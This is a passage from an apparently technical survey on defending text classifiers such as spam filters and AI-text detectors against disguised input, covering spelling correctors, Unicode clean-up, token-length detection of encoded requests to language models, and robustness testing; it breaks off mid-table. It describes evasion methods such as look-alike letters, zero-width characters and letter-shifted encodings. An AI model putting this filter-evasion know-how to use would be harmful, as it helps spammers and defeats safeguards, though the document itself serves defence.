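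Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, examined how three language models recover words from text cut into single characters. At each layer, they compared the model's internal values for every character with the embeddings of all tokens in its vocabulary. They counted a word as recovered if its normal token was among the five closest matches at any position.

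| Model | Normal tokens recovered, at the best layer | Accuracy lost on four question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96% to 97% | 3.5 to 7.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% to 55% | 2.3 to 9.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% to 71% | 30.8 to 35.8 points |

Llama recovered more words than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so the share alone doesn't explain the result, and timing seems to matter too. Llama recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest much later. When Yang and colleagues erased the recovered words from the internal values starting at an early layer, accuracy dropped sharply in all three models, while erasing them only in late layers did little harm. Words recovered in late layers apparently come too late to help the model process the sentence.

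All the words were correctly spelled, as in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, so the results are only indirect evidence about misspellings. A small classifier such as BERT may also be worse at reassembling words than these much larger models.

### Six ways to treat an unrecognised word

The front end can decide what the classifier receives in place of a word it doesn't recognise. The right choice for a misspelling can be wrong for a rare name, as a message containing "suspensoin" and the surname "Okonkwo" illustrates:

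| Choice | "suspensoin" | "Okonkwo" |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the word | Nothing | Nothing |
| Keep a placeholder | (unknown) | (unknown) |
| Pass the word through | suspensoin | Okonkwo |
| Substitute a neutral word | a | a |
| Back off to a broader model | suspension, if that model knows the word | Okonkwo, if that model knows the name |
| Correct the spelling | suspension | Okonkwo, or a wrong "correction" |

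Dropping an unknown word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "this is nto safe" becomes "this is safe". Replacing it with a placeholder at least marks the gap for a model that reads words in order. Leaving the word unchanged helps only if the classifier can use its letters. A word-level model will convert it to the unknown token anyway, while a subword model receives it in pieces, whether it is a surname or a misspelling.

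A neutral word appears about equally often in every class, so it adds almost no evidence. In the example filter, "a" would have a weight near zero, and the misspelled message would have a z of −0.7. Only the last two choices can restore the 2.0 for "suspension".

### The recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues

As a defence, Pruthi and colleagues put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. For words the recogniser does not know, they compared passing the word through, substituting a neutral word and backing off to a broader model. The recogniser is trained separately from the classifier, so it can serve several classifiers and learn from text without class labels.

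The recogniser builds on an earlier design by Sakaguchi and colleagues that describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. Swapping two inner letters doesn't change the description, so "prize" and "przie" have the same one. The description of "prjze" has a "j" in place of the "i" but is otherwise the same. A recurrent neural network processes these descriptions across the whole sentence in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position. Each prediction is either one of 10,000 words from the film reviews or "unknown".

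When the recogniser labels a word "unknown", the backoff strategy determines what the classifier receives. The pass-through strategy sends the original string, and the neutral strategy sends "a". The background strategy uses a second recogniser, trained on 54,000 other film reviews with a vocabulary of more than 78,000 words. The larger recogniser makes more mistakes on familiar words than the smaller one, so it serves only as the fallback.

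Pruthi and colleagues tested the defence by letting an attacker swap, drop, add or replace one inner letter of a word in a review. Replacement letters had to come from neighbouring keys on the keyboard, and the attacker could not edit very common words or words of up to three letters. The attacker tried every permitted edit until one changed the decision, so the one-edit result is the robust accuracy. For two edits, the attacker kept the most damaging first edit and tried every second one, which can miss successful pairs. The attack targeted the recogniser and classifier together.

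The figures below are for a BERT classifier that decides whether a review is favourable. The error rate is the share of words the corrector gets wrong when nearly every longer word contains an edit.

| Defence | Word error rate | Accuracy, no edits | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random edits | | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
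| Training on successful attacks | | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline, an ordinary spelling corrector | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Editing one well-chosen letter halves BERT's accuracy, and the best defence restores it to 75.0%. Such edits rarely misled readers. In a check of 50 edited reviews that had fooled a classifier, 48 still expressed the original opinion, compared with 49 of 50 unedited ones. Extra training hardly helped, because the models didn't generalise to edits of new words.

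Accuracy also depended on the type of edit. Behind the neutral-word recogniser, BERT's accuracy was 88.3% both with no edits and under any single swap, as the order-free description would suggest. The remaining losses came from adding, dropping or replacing a letter, because these edits change the letter counts.

The defence works less well when the attacker can edit more words. In tests by Jones and colleagues, where the attacker could edit every word, BERT with this kind of corrector averaged 35.3% accuracy.

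Without a defence, one edit lowered the accuracy of BERT, a subword model, by 44.5 points. A neural network that read whole words lost 20.6 points, from 79.2% to 58.6%, and one that read characters lost 37.7, from 70.3% to 32.6%. This seems to contradict Gröndahl and colleagues, but their edits followed fixed rules, while the attacker here could choose among edits. A word model turns most misspellings of "beautiful" into the same unknown token, so the attacker gains nothing by trying more of them. A subword or character model receives a different input for each misspelling, and one of those inputs may cause an error.

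### Sensitivity

Pruthi and colleagues call this freedom to choose the system's sensitivity. Take a sentence s and its n edited versions s′₁ to s′ₙ. W is the recogniser, V is the step that converts its output to the classifier's tokens, and u counts how many of the results are different:

sensitivity = average over sentences of u(V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ))) / n

Suppose "prize" has 100 edited versions. The recogniser turns 70 into "prize" and 10 into "price", and marks the other 20 as unknown. With the neutral strategy, the classifier can receive only "prize", "price" or "a", so the sensitivity is 3%. With pass-through and a subword classifier, it can receive "prize", "price" or any of the 20 misspellings, so the sensitivity is 22%. A background model might restore 15 of the 20 to "prize" but turn the last five into five other words. The sensitivity would be 7%, higher than with the neutral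 strategy, although the background model recognises more words correctly.

For classifiers that use subwords or characters, measured sensitivity was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background model and 11.3% with the neutral word. The background model had the lowest word error rate, but BERT did slightly better with the neutral word. That difference is weak evidence on its own. In the table, all of BERT's accuracies under one or two edits with a corrector or recogniser in front are multiples of half a point, which is consistent with a test set of 200 reviews. If so, a gap of 2 points would be four reviews.

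The word network is a clearer case. Its accuracy under one edit was 59.6% with the background model in front and 63.2% with either pass-through or the neutral word, even though the background model made about a third fewer recognition errors. Sensitivity was also highest with the background model, at 13.1% against 11.3%. A lower average error rate doesn't guarantee better resistance to attack, because it counts all mistakes equally and an attacker needs only one that changes the decision.

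Low sensitivity is useful only if the recogniser is also accurate, just as stability in *Robust Encodings* is useful only with fidelity. The neutral word reduces accuracy when rare words matter. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% because it replaced correctly spelled names. Pass-through kept clean accuracy at 89.0% and reached 84.5% under one edit, compared with 82.5% for the neutral word. Losing some names could do less harm in a spam filter than in a system that compares news reports.

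### Later spelling correctors

Later correctors make better use of context. *NeuSpell* (Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig, 2020) tested ten correctors on about 70,000 real spelling mistakes in English learners' writing. Aspell, a widely used free corrector that looks at words in isolation, fixed 48.7%. The recogniser design that Pruthi and colleagues had built on fixed 76.7%, and the best system, which added embeddings from the language model ELMo, fixed 79.8%. Training on common human misspellings and realistic letter errors, instead of random letter errors, raised the share of mistakes fixed by about 10 points or more.

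The share of mistakes fixed doesn't show how many correct words a corrector damages. Only 6.8% of the words in this test were misspelled, so a program that changed nothing would leave 93.2% correct. The BERT corrector fixed 79.1% of the mistakes but ended at 93.4%, so it damaged nearly as many words as it repaired. A version with ELMo fixed 78.5% and ended at 98.0%, so it damaged only about one correct word in 200. For a filter that receives mostly clean mail, the ELMo version is a much better choice.

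Some misspellings have two plausible corrections, as "thaught" could be "taught" or "thought". On 322 sentences with such mistakes, Aspell fixed 18.9% and the BERT corrector 72.1%. But better correction only modestly improved accuracy under attack. When Jayanthi and colleagues repeated the film-review test with the word network, the new corrector raised accuracy from 63.2% to 64.0% under one edit and from 52.4% to 58.0% under two. Their correctors also leave unknown words unchanged, which is the most sensitive option for a subword classifier.

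*BERT-Defense* (2021) avoids training on particular kinds of error. For each word in the text, it combines the edit distance to every dictionary word with BERT's estimate of how well each dictionary word fits the sentence. In "claim your free prjze", "prize" is close to the misspelt word and fits the sentence. On a varied set of visual and spelling edits, this method clearly outperformed a spelling corrector and the recogniser from Pruthi and colleagues, and did about as well as people who had seen three examples.

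A large language model can correct spelling without special training. *Genshin* (Peng, Liu and Wang, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to restore texts before a smaller model classified them. An attacker replaced characters or words at random, up to 128 times per text, until the classifier made a mistake. Each test used 256 short texts.

| Edit | Film reviews: unedited → edited → restored | Spam: unedited → edited → restored |
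|---|---|---|
| 15% of characters | 97.7% → 14.8% → 92.6% | 87.9% → 34.8% → 87.5% |
| 30% of characters | 97.7% → 19.5% → 75.0% | 87.9% → 44.5% → 80.9% |
| 15% of words | 97.7% → 18.4% → 50.4% | 87.9% → 62.1% → 79.7% |

Replaced words were much harder to restore than damaged ones, because none of their letters remained. Restoration also required context. When Peng and colleagues damaged sentences made of random words, GPT-3.5 restored almost nothing, and at higher damage rates its guesses could make the text worse.

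The 92.6% isn't comparable with the 75.0% in the earlier test. Peng and colleagues' attacker searched for texts that fooled the classifier on its own, and GPT-3.5 then repaired them. An attacker who could test the whole system might find misspellings that the language model restores wrongly. But GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would probably restore more.

A separate correction step also takes time. *ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using restoration on 1,000 real Chinese text messages, split about equally between fraud, gambling, pornography and harmless messages. All the methods used the same language model with 9 billion parameters.

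| System | Accuracy | Average time per message |
|---|---|---|
| Classify directly | 75.8% | 0.67 s |
| Classify directly, with 20,000 more disguised training examples | 80.6% | 0.68 s |
| Restore the text, then classify | 83.4% | 1.42 s |
| Learn to restore in training, then classify directly | 86.6% | 0.71 s |

For the last system, the researchers first trained the model to mark each disguised phrase, name the type of disguise and write out the normal text. They then trained it mainly to give the class alone. It no longer writes a corrected message for each text, so it is almost as fast as the direct classifier, and a wrong correction can't mislead a later step. It flagged 2.8% of harmless messages (about seven in this test), the same as the two-step system. A rate that high would be a nuisance on a phone network where most messages are harmless.

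Correctors also need a standard to correct towards, and Sperduti and Moreo point out that there often isn't one. "Labor" and "labour" are both right, and a writer may intend a dialect spelling. A corrector for a toxicity detector should leave such forms alone unless there is good reason to think they hide another word.

### Few characters per token as a warning sign

A front end can also use token length to detect disguised text, which byte-pair encoding splits into shorter tokens than ordinary English. *Broken-Token* detects encoded requests to language models by dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens and flagging texts that fall below a threshold. A 613-character passage from a speech by Martin Luther King took 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. With every letter moved three places along the alphabet, the same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

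The test used about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each: shifted letters, reversed text, digits in place of letters, and two computer encodings. The best thresholds were 2.69 for Qwen 3's tokeniser, 2.71 for Llama 3.2's, 2.81 for Gemma 3's and 2.92 for GPT-4o's. Overall accuracy was between 99.7% and 99.9%, and the method worked on texts as short as about three tokens. It adds almost no computation, because the system has to tokenise the text anyway.

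For each tokeniser, four of the five disguises gave exactly the same accuracy. This suggests that nearly all the errors were false alarms on the same ordinary prompts. If so, the false positive rate was roughly 0.4% to 1.2%, depending on the tokeniser. Even a rate this low could produce mostly false alarms, because disguised messages are rare in most mail. If 100 of 100,000 messages were disguised throughout, a rate of 0.8% would produce about 800 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones.

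A single disguised word may not lower the average number of characters per token enough to be detected. In the earlier example, "Claim your free prize now!" has 26 characters and six tokens, an average of 4.3. Changing "prize" to "pr1ze" raises the count to eight tokens and lowers the average to 3.25, which is still above all four thresholds. *Broken-Token* suggests checking a sliding window of a few tokens instead. A window of three would flag "pr", "1" and "ze", but it would also flag the harmless phrase "I am at", which averages only 2.67 characters per token if each word includes the space before it, so short windows need a lower threshold.

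Names and code are likely to cause false alarms for the same reason. A Polish surname, a part number or a line of code can break into short tokens even when the writer is hiding nothing. *Broken-Token* has no separate results for names or code, so a developer whose users send invoices or code would have to measure the false-alarm rate.

The problem is worse in other scripts. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic prompts had so few characters per token that the method could no longer separate them from disguised English. The proposed remedy is to add GPT-2's tokeniser, which was trained mostly on English and splits many foreign characters into incomplete byte sequences. It needs six tokens for a three-character Chinese greeting. Converting such tokens back to text one by one produces more characters than the original contained, so the system can identify the script as non-Latin and skip the threshold.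 One emoji in an English message can trigger the same exemption, so it should cover only the text in the other script. Languages such as Polish and Vietnamese use Latin letters and would need their own thresholds.

Given these false alarms, the value is better used as one feature among many than as a reason to block a message. A system can also use it to decide when to run slower steps, such as running a corrector only on words with unusually short tokens.

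### Detecting rare synonyms

An attacker can also replace a telling word with a correctly spelled synonym. A spelling corrector won't catch the change, but the synonym is often rarer than the original. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) reports that in one common attack on long film reviews, the substitutes were typically about 12 times rarer in the training text than the words they replaced.

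Their method reverses the change and checks what happens to the score:

1. Find every word in the text X whose training frequency is below a cut-off.
2. Replace it with the most frequent word of similar meaning, if that word is more common, to get a new text X′.
3. Compare the classifier's confidence in its original decision on X and on X′.
4. Flag the text if confidence falls by more than a threshold γ.

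In one example, an attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the RoBERTa classifier judged the review unfavourable with 56.3% confidence. The method changed the two rare words back to "smart" and "sweet", which restored the favourable decision with 99.9% confidence.

On long reviews, the method detected between 76.4% and 92.0% of successful attacks, depending on the attack, with a false positive rate of 9.3%. On short reviews, it detected 57.0% to 74.7%, with a false positive rate of 11.4%. The highest F1 was 91.4%, but half the texts in that test were attacked. If only 10 of 1,000 long reviews were attacked, the method would detect eight or nine of them and raise about 92 false alarms.

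The method is more useful as a normalisation step that replaces rare words and classifies the result without flagging anything. Against the attack with the 12-fold difference in frequency, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy on long reviews from 41.0% to 75.4%. On unedited reviews, it lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points for long texts and 1.8 for short ones. An attacker could use only substitutes as common as the original words, but in preliminary tests by Mozes and colleagues this made the attacks much weaker because fewer synonyms were available.

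## Deciding whether to normalise in training, at prediction time or both

Text passes through the front end both when the model learns from labelled examples and when it classifies new messages, so every normalisation step involves choosing whether to apply it at one stage or both. Mozes and colleagues replaced rare words only in the texts to be classified, not in the training data. Formento and colleagues got better results from stripping punctuation when they also retrained the model on unpunctuated text.

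### The four combinations

Suppose that some training messages spell "prize" with a Cyrillic "і", and that a new message does the same.

| Training text | Text at prediction | Spellings the model learns from | Spelling it receives later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | Both | Cyrillic |
| Normalised | Raw | Ordinary only | Cyrillic |
| Raw | Normalised | Both | Ordinary |
| Normalised | Normalised | Ordinary only | Ordinary |

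Of the three options, normalising only the training text is the one that leaves the model to classify spellings absent from its training data. If the training data contains no disguised words, normalising it doesn't affect this problem, and only the choice at prediction time matters. Sperduti and Moreo note that many industrial systems normalise only at prediction time, by putting a spelling corrector in front of a model designed for clean text.

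The usual advice is to apply the same normalisation in training and at prediction time. *Common pitfalls*, from the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular Python machine-learning library, states that any transformation used in training must also be applied to test and production data. In its example, a simple model predicts one number from another, and rescaling the inputs in training but not in testing raises the mean squared error from 0.90 to 62.80. The guide recommends storing the transformations and the model in a single object, called a pipeline, so that nobody forgets a step.

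Rescaling changes every input, so applying it differently in training and at prediction time spoils every prediction. Text normalisation steps vary in how many messages they change. Lowercasing changes nearly every English message, while replacing Cyrillic look-alikes changes hardly any. Applying the same step in training and at prediction time should therefore matter much more for lowercasing than for look-alikes.

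### Mismatch on ordinary text

Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022), in *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, measured the harm to accuracy from cleaning steps that change most texts. They expanded contractions, removed everything except letters and digits, dropped single characters and lowercased the rest. They fine-tuned a cased BERT model on four datasets. One of these, TREC-6, contains short factual questions, which the model classifies by the type of answer they need, such as a person, a place or a number. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

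| Training text | Test text | Film reviews | TREC-6 | Tweets | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 90.62 | 96.16 | 67.19 | 97.66 |
| Cleaned | Uncleaned | 90.73 | 86.44 | 67.44 | 98.43 |
| Uncleaned | Uncleaned | 91.11 | 97.24 | 68.26 | 98.02 |
| Uncleaned | Cleaned | 90.01 | 93.00 | 67.14 | 94.97 |

On TREC-6, the accuracy of the model trained on cleaned text fell from 96.16% to 86.44% when the test questions were uncleaned, which means it got about 49 more of the 500 questions wrong. The other three datasets showed no such drop. TREC-6 questions average about ten tokens, so the capitals and question marks missing from the training text probably make up a larger share of the input.

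The opposite mismatch lowered the score by 4.2 points on TREC-6 and 3.1 on BBC News. But BERT did best on three of the four datasets with no cleaning, and on the fourth, BBC News, cleaning both the training and prediction text was still slightly worse than cleaning neither. Using the same cleaning in training and at prediction time avoids a mismatch, but the cleaning itself may not help.

Removing stop words made the mismatch far worse. The score of a BERT model trained on uncleaned TREC-6 questions fell from 96.88% to 48.80% when the test questions were cleaned and their stop words removed. Standard stop-word lists include "who", "where" and "when", which often determine the type of answer.

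For a model that looks up whole words, the stage at which the developer builds the vocabulary also matters. Miyajiwala and colleagues trained an LSTM, a kind of recurrent neural network, on BBC articles with stop words removed, then tested it on uncleaned articles. The LSTM used pretrained word embeddings that stayed fixed during training.

| Vocabulary built | Unknown tokens in uncleaned test text | Accuracy, cleaned test text | Accuracy, uncleaned test text |
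|---|---|---|---|
| After cleaning | 48% | 95.73% | 65.98% |
| Before cleaning | 3% | 94.79% | 88.54% |

Building the vocabulary after cleaning left out the stop words and punctuation, so nearly half the tokens in an uncleaned article became unknown. The unknown token had appeared in training in place of rare words, which the researchers had dropped from the vocabulary, but in uncleaned articles it mostly replaced words like "the" and "of". Building the vocabulary before cleaning kept these words distinct and reduced the loss from 29.8 points to 6.3. The remaining loss is unsurprising, since the network had still not been trained on sentences containing stop words.

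With the lighter cleaning that kept stop words, only 6% of the tokens became unknown and the LSTM lost 4.1 points. A developer can avoid the problem by building the vocabulary from text preprocessed in exactly the same way as new messages will be.

### The DeBERTa-ConPara experiment

Unicode clean-up rarely changes ordinary English, so it is a better test of whether training and prediction texts need the same treatment. Mady and colleagues built their AI-text detector on DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained transformer, and trained it on 1.55 million texts, half of them written by people. About a third of the texts came from RAID, a benchmark that contains texts both unedited and with eleven kinds of edit. The team submitted every version of its detector to RAID's hidden test of 672,000 rows, for which only the organisers have the answers.

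The factorial experiment tested every combination of three choices: whether to normalise the training text, whether to normalise at prediction time, and whether to add 30 handcrafted features such as sentence length. The features lowered detection in every setting, so the four versions without them give the clearest comparison. The figures are detection rates, in per cent, at a false positive rate of 1%.

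| Training text | Text at prediction | All rows | Unedited | Look-alike letters | Zero-width spaces | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.52 | 95.44 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 83.1 |
| Normalised | Raw | 79.48 | 95.28 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 82.8 |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78 | 97.17 | 85.8 | 73.8 | 88.9 |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.57 | 96.98 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 89.6 |

Normalising only the training text was clearly the worst choice, as expected from the usual advice. Unexpectedly, normalising only at prediction time scored highest.

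Mady and colleagues trace the poor result to their training data. Normalisation can exactly reverse look-alike letters, zero-width spaces and extra spaces, so it made the edited texts identical to their originals, and a routine deduplication step then removed them. In a matched sample of 1,892 RAID rows, only 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4%. The model was therefore not trained on these edits and was vulnerable to them in text that had not been normalised. Keeping the duplicates would not have helped, because they no longer contained the edits.

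This explains the 79.48%, but not why training on raw text beat training on normalised text when both models were tested on normalised text. Normalisation had already removed the look-alikes and hidden characters, so training on them should not have helped. The model trained on raw text was also 1.5 points ahead on unedited rows. The extra RAID rows may have helped it, or its 2.05-point lead over all rows may be chance. Mady and colleagues ran each configuration once, and when they trained one with three random seeds, its detection rate varied by 10.68 points.

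The effect of normalising at prediction time is much more certain. The table's four rows come from only two trained models, and each model classified the same test texts with and without normalisation, so differences between training runs can't explain the gains of 15.04 and 2.79 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence for normalising at prediction time but weak evidence for leaving the training text raw. Raw training also did better in both comparisons with the handcrafted features, which gives it some further support.

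Nearly all of the gain came from two of the twelve categories, look-alike letters and zero-width spaces. The model trained on normalised text had detection rates of 11.05% and 1.12% on these edits when its input was left raw, and 95.4% when its input was normalised too. The model trained on raw text already caught 85.78% and 73.80% without normalisation, and 96.98% with it. The paper's summary compares the first model's rates on raw input with the second model's rate on normalised input.

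The overall gain also depends on how common the two edits are. They make up about a sixth of the twelve categories in this test. If only one AI-written text in a thousand contained them, normalising the input of the model trained on raw text would raise its overall detection rate by less than 0.02 points, though it would still matter for the texts that contained them.

### Ordinary benchmarks and other pretrained models

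On benchmarks without such edits, normalisation made no practical difference. Mady and colleagues tested the same four versions on HC3 Plus and MAGE, two collections of human and AI-written text. The versions' average balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, ranged from 93.14% to 93.55%. For each trained model, the detection rate at 1% false positives was the same to four decimal places with and without normalisation at prediction time. The small differences in balanced accuracy probably arose because each version had its own threshold.

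The team also trained two other pretrained models on the same raw text and normalised their input at prediction time. These are the detection rates at 1% false positives:

| Model | All rows | Unedited rows | Growth in tokens for words with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 96.57% | 96.98% | 4.12 times |
| BERT-large | 90.54% | 92.31% | 3.40 times |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.23% | 69.68% | 4.00 times |

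All three tokenisers split words with look-alike letters into several times as many pieces, so DeBERTa isn't the only model with this weakness. The comparison doesn't repeat the factorial experiment, because the team never tested BERT and RoBERTa on uncleaned texts. It does show that the choice of model can matter more than where to normalise. RoBERTa was nine points ahead of BERT on the team's own validation data but 19 points behind on the hidden test.

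### Adding normalisation to a finished detector

Someone using a detector trained by another organisation can normalise only at prediction time. Mady and colleagues tried this with Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no training on labelled examples because it measures how predictable a text is to an existing language model. Normalisation raised its AUC (0.5 is chance) from 0.604 to 0.875 for zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 for look-alike characters. AUC for the other ten categories changed by at most 0.025.

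Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, cleaned the input to nine existing detectors and kept the detectors' original thresholds. For all nine, this returned detection of texts with zero-width characters to its level on unedited text. Detection of texts with look-alike letters returned to between 86% and 104% of that level. Before cleaning, one simple detector flagged 98.5% of human-written documents containing zero-width characters; after cleaning, it flagged 1.0%. Cleaning did not change detection of texts altered by synonym substitution.

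These results used a table of 47 look-alikes that the researchers matched to the substitutions in RAID. When they replaced it with the full Unicode table, four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more unedited human texts. The full table altered 15% of unedited documents, compared with 3% for the small one, and the detectors had not been trained on text altered this way. Normalising only at prediction time is safe as long as it leaves nearly all ordinary messages unchanged.

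That condition depends on the language. The clean-up in DeBERTa-ConPara also strips accents, which hardly affects English. If it were applied to Vietnamese or Polish only at prediction time, a model trained on accented text would receive unaccented input, which greatly reduced performance in *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?*.

### Training on edited examples

A developer can add edited copies of the training texts, with the same labels, instead of reversing edits. This form of data augmentation needs no rule for undoing an edit, so it can also cover typos and paraphrases.

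*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested augmentation on a BERT spam filter for text messages. The study edited 300 spam messages in nine ways and compared three versions of the filter: one with no extra training, one also trained on spam edited with inserted letters and invisible characters, and one also trained on all nine edits. The figures are percentages of spam detected.

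| Test messages | No edited examples | Two kinds of edit | All nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Added spaces | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Invisible characters | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |

Training on two kinds of edit helped with look-alikes, but the filter still scored 19.8 points below the version trained on look-alikes. Salman and colleagues conclude that the benefit carries over well between similar edits and poorly to very different ones. The evidence that it carries over well between similar edits is thin, because the filter that had not trained on edits already caught at least 94% of the spam with visible edits and had little room to improve. The 99.5% figure may also be optimistic, since the paper is inconsistent about whether the edited training examples came from the training set or the test set.

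Salman and colleagues didn't test normalisation, but it would be a suitable defence against both Unicode edits in the table. Deleting zero-width characters restores the original message exactly, whereas training on all nine edits left detection of messages with invisible characters at 94.6%, no better than before. Both edits are also practical for spammers, since messages containing invisible characters and look-alikes arrived intact in a check with real phones.

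Augmentation can also raise the false positive rate. After training on all nine edits, the filter wrongly flagged 0.82% of harmless messages, up from 0.30% (41 instead of 15 out of 5,000). This is probably because the researchers edited only spam, so the filter learned to treat unusual characters as evidence of spam. Consistent with this, the retrained filter caught spam with eight of the nine edits slightly more often than unedited spam. Adding edited copies of harmless messages to the training data would make unusual characters a weaker sign of spam. RAID includes edited human texts as well as edited AI-written ones.

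More augmentation can improve detection on one benchmark and reduce it on another. Mady and colleagues retrained their best version on all of RAID's labelled data, with about six times as many edited examples. Detection rose by 0.55 points on the hidden test but fell by 3.42 points on MAGE.

Augmentation gives less protection against a sender who searches for an edit that works. BERT trained on random typos remained fragile in the GLUE experiment by Jones and colleagues, and Pruthi and colleagues found that a word recogniser in front of the classifier worked much better than extra training. Training can't cover every misspelling, but a single normalisation rule can reverse a whole family of edits.

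### When to combine them

Normalisation suits edits that a rule can reverse with little risk, such as zero-width characters inside English words. Augmentation, which means training on edited examples, suits edits that leave several plausible originals, such as typos. A filter that faces both kinds can use both methods, as Górski and colleagues did with Baszta, where normalisation still helped with look-alike letters that the classifier had trained on.

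Developers may also want to keep some look-alikes and hidden characters in the training data, even if the front end will normally remove them, because every table of look-alikes is incomplete and a new character may get through. In the DeBERTa-ConPara experiment, without normalisation at prediction time, the model trained on raw text still caught 74% to 86% of the texts, compared with 1% to 11% for the model trained on normalised text. A developer who needs to delete duplicates can do so before normalising, or keep one raw copy of each edited text.

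Steps that change ordinary messages, such as lowercasing, deleting punctuation or stripping accents, should be the same in training and at prediction time. If the developer adds such a step to a transformer that has already been trained, further training on normalised text can recover much of the lost accuracy, as it did when Formento and colleagues stripped punctuation.

A word-count filter is also safer with the same repairs in training and at prediction time. Suppose that "fr33" is common in the raw training data and has a weight of 2.5, while "free" has a weight of 1.2 (again invented). Repairing "fr33" only at prediction time would lower z for "Claim your fr33 prize now!" from 2.8 to 1.5, and the score from 0.94 to 0.82. If the training data is repaired too, all the disguised examples count towards the weight of "free", and the front end can record the number of repairs as a separate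 feature.

In *Modeling the Attack*, Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to a transformer that detects AI-written text. Their system normalises each text, then gives the classifier the original along with measures of how far the two versions differ, such as Levenshtein distance and embedding similarity. On sentence-level edits such as paraphrases, the classifier detected 82.6% of AI-written texts at 1% false positives, compared with 48.8% for a model that had only trained on edited examples.

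That gain is hard to interpret, because normalisation can't undo a paraphrase. The dataset had only 1,087 human texts, about 109 of them in the test set, so a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to roughly one text. The augmented training data for the comparison model also contained edited AI-written texts but no edited human ones. If the new system used the same data, it could have learned to treat any sign of editing as evidence of AI. The measurements meant to make the detector more robust might then cause it to flag a person whose word processor had inserted hidden characters.

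## Testing whether the finished classifier resists edits

Many of the results so far were hard to compare because the systems faced different edits, used different thresholds or received few harmless texts. A developer who is choosing between front ends can avoid most of these problems by testing them all in the same way:

1. Write down which edits the test permits.
2. Check that people still read the edited texts correctly.
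3. Change one front-end step at a time.
4. Set the threshold on unedited text and keep it there.
5. Report each type of edit separately.
6. Measure false positives on ordinary text, including informal writing.

### Choosing edits that people can still read

The list of permitted edits should state their types, how many a text may contain and where they may fall. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which concerns the text side of the image-matching model CLIP, describes the usual limits. Most researchers keep the Levenshtein distance small. Some allow a letter to be replaced only by one on a neighbouring key, which imitates real typos, and some forbid edits that create a new English word. The last rule stops "prize" from becoming "price", which would change what the message offers, but it also excludes common slips such as "form" for "from".

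Typos for the test can come from real messages or from a program. Sperduti and Moreo describe a hybrid method that takes mistakes from lists of real misspellings and inserts them into correct text. This gives realistic errors in texts whose class the developer already knows.

If people can't tell what an edited text means, a wrong classification isn't evidence of a weak classifier. To check whether people still understand the edited texts, the developer can mix them with unedited ones, ask people to classify them all without saying which were edited, and compare people's error rates on the two groups. The unedited texts are needed because people disagree about those too. Asking people only to identify disguised characters, as Wang and colleagues did, shows that they can read the text but not that they would still give it the same label.

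### One step at a time, at a fixed threshold

If a developer adds look-alike folding and digit repair together, a gain from one can hide harm from the other. It is better to test the complete front end, then test it again with each step switched off in turn. If a step runs only at prediction time, the same trained model can be used with and without it. The developer needs to train the model several times with and without any step that also changes the training text, because single runs can differ by chance.

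The threshold matters because moving it can change a robustness figure completely. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested an AI-text detector at two thresholds:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written research abstracts flagged | 76.3% | 0% |
| Machine-written texts detected | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Success rate of look-alike letters | 30% | 97% |

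At a threshold of 0.5, the detector seems to resist look-alike letters fairly well, but it also flags most human abstracts, and a detector that flagged everything would resist every edit.

*NormDetect* set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 0.1% of 3,000 human-written documents, and used the same threshold for every edit. It counted false positives on 7,521 other human-written documents. Fast-DetectGPT detected 60.3% of the AI-written texts and NormDetect's own detector detected 55.5%, but Fast-DetectGPT also flagged 21 human-written documents, compared with 8 for NormDetect's detector. When the threshold for NormDetect's detector was lowered so that it also flagged 21, the two detection rates were within one percentage point of each other.

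### Two front ends compared

Suppose front end A lowercases text and deletes zero-width characters. Front end B does the same and also replaces look-alike letters and digits with the letters they imitate. The test set has 9,000 harmless messages and 1,000 spam messages, and each front end's threshold is set to flag 1% of the unedited harmless messages. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Front end A | Front end B |
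|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Spam detected, unedited | 95% | 93% |
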